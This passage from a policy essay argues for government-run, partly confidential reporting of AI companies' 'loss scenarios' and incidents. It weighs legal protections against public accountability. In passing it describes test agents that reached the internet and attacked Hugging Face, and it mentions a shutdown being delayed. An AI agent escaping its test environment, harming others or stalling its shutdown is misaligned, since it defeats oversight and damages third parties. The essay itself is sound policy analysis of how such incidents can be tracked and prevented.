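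NASA is the model for an intermediary. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that companies voluntarily and anonymously report incidents to a government-run database, which would send back trend analysis and advice on good practice. The proposal is partly a response to evidence from Schwarcz and his co-authors that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It covers only incidents, but such a database could also hold loss scenarios.

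Anonymity is much harder to preserve with a handful of frontier companies than with thousands of pilots. A scenario that mentions a particular kind of agent or the number of people on a security team could identify the company that wrote it. So the intermediary would do better to know which company wrote each scenario and promise not to tell regulators. It could then pass the emergency commands to planners under the company's name and publish the causes without naming the company. The Frontier Model Forum could do some of this with its existing system, but its members fund it, so officials might reasonably prefer an independent body.

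Of these arrangements, only a legal duty solves the problem that, when writing loss scenarios is optional, the company that examines its weaknesses most carefully creates the most evidence against itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore recommends requiring companies to produce documentation that outsiders can scrutinise. If every developer had to write loss scenarios, writing one would no longer look like an admission, and companies that didn't would be breaking the law.

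Companies required to share loss scenarios might comply only on paper. Their lawyers could write the scenarios and reduce LS7.3.1 to "a shutdown may be delayed due to operational factors". The law can't easily require candour, but an auditor could compare what a company files with what its engineers say, and people using a vague scenario in an exercise would soon find it useless.

A law can require companies to share information and also protect them when they do. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyber incidents, and provides that a report won't by itself create liability or waive privilege. Denmark also combined a reporting duty with legal protection in aviation. A similar law for loss scenarios could require each large developer to give a named agency its emergency commands and a few scenarios, and bar anyone from using those copies in court.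 Before passing it, a legislature could run a one-year voluntary trial to see whether planners use what they receive.

### Public accountability

The argument against these protections is that people harmed by AI systems need to find out what the companies knew. California argues in its complaint that investigators can't prevent further incidents without clearly understanding what went wrong. Suppose OpenAI had given an agency a scenario in May about test agents reaching the internet, and the law had then protected the company from any lawsuit about that failure. OpenAI could have left the problem unfixed, and Hugging Face would have had less chance of compensation when the agents attacked it in July. A company could even file scenarios for every problem it didn't want to fix. Confidentiality also keeps voters and journalists from learning about weaknesses and criticising them.

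The usual reply is that the public loses nothing through secrecy if the information would otherwise not be written down or shared. This is persuasive for pilots, whose mistakes might otherwise stay unknown, but weaker for AI companies. Interviews by Schwarcz and his co-authors suggest that companies keep doing security work before an incident even without special protection, so a broad immunity would take something from the public in exchange for documents that would mostly have existed anyway.

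A better reply is to protect the copy a company shares with the government, but not the conduct it describes. Hugging Face could not use the agency's copy of the May scenario, but it could still demand OpenAI's original, question the engineer who wrote it and argue that the company should have stopped the tests. Sharing the scenario would add no risk for OpenAI beyond what it took on by writing it, and California could investigate as before.

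Some accountability would still be lost, because plaintiffs can't ask for a document unless they know it might exist. A government could make up for this by publishing how many scenarios each company submitted, how many described something that had already happened, and how many the company had fixed. None of these numbers would help an attacker. If a company had left 40 of its 50 scenarios unfixed for a year, legislators, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers would know what to ask about.
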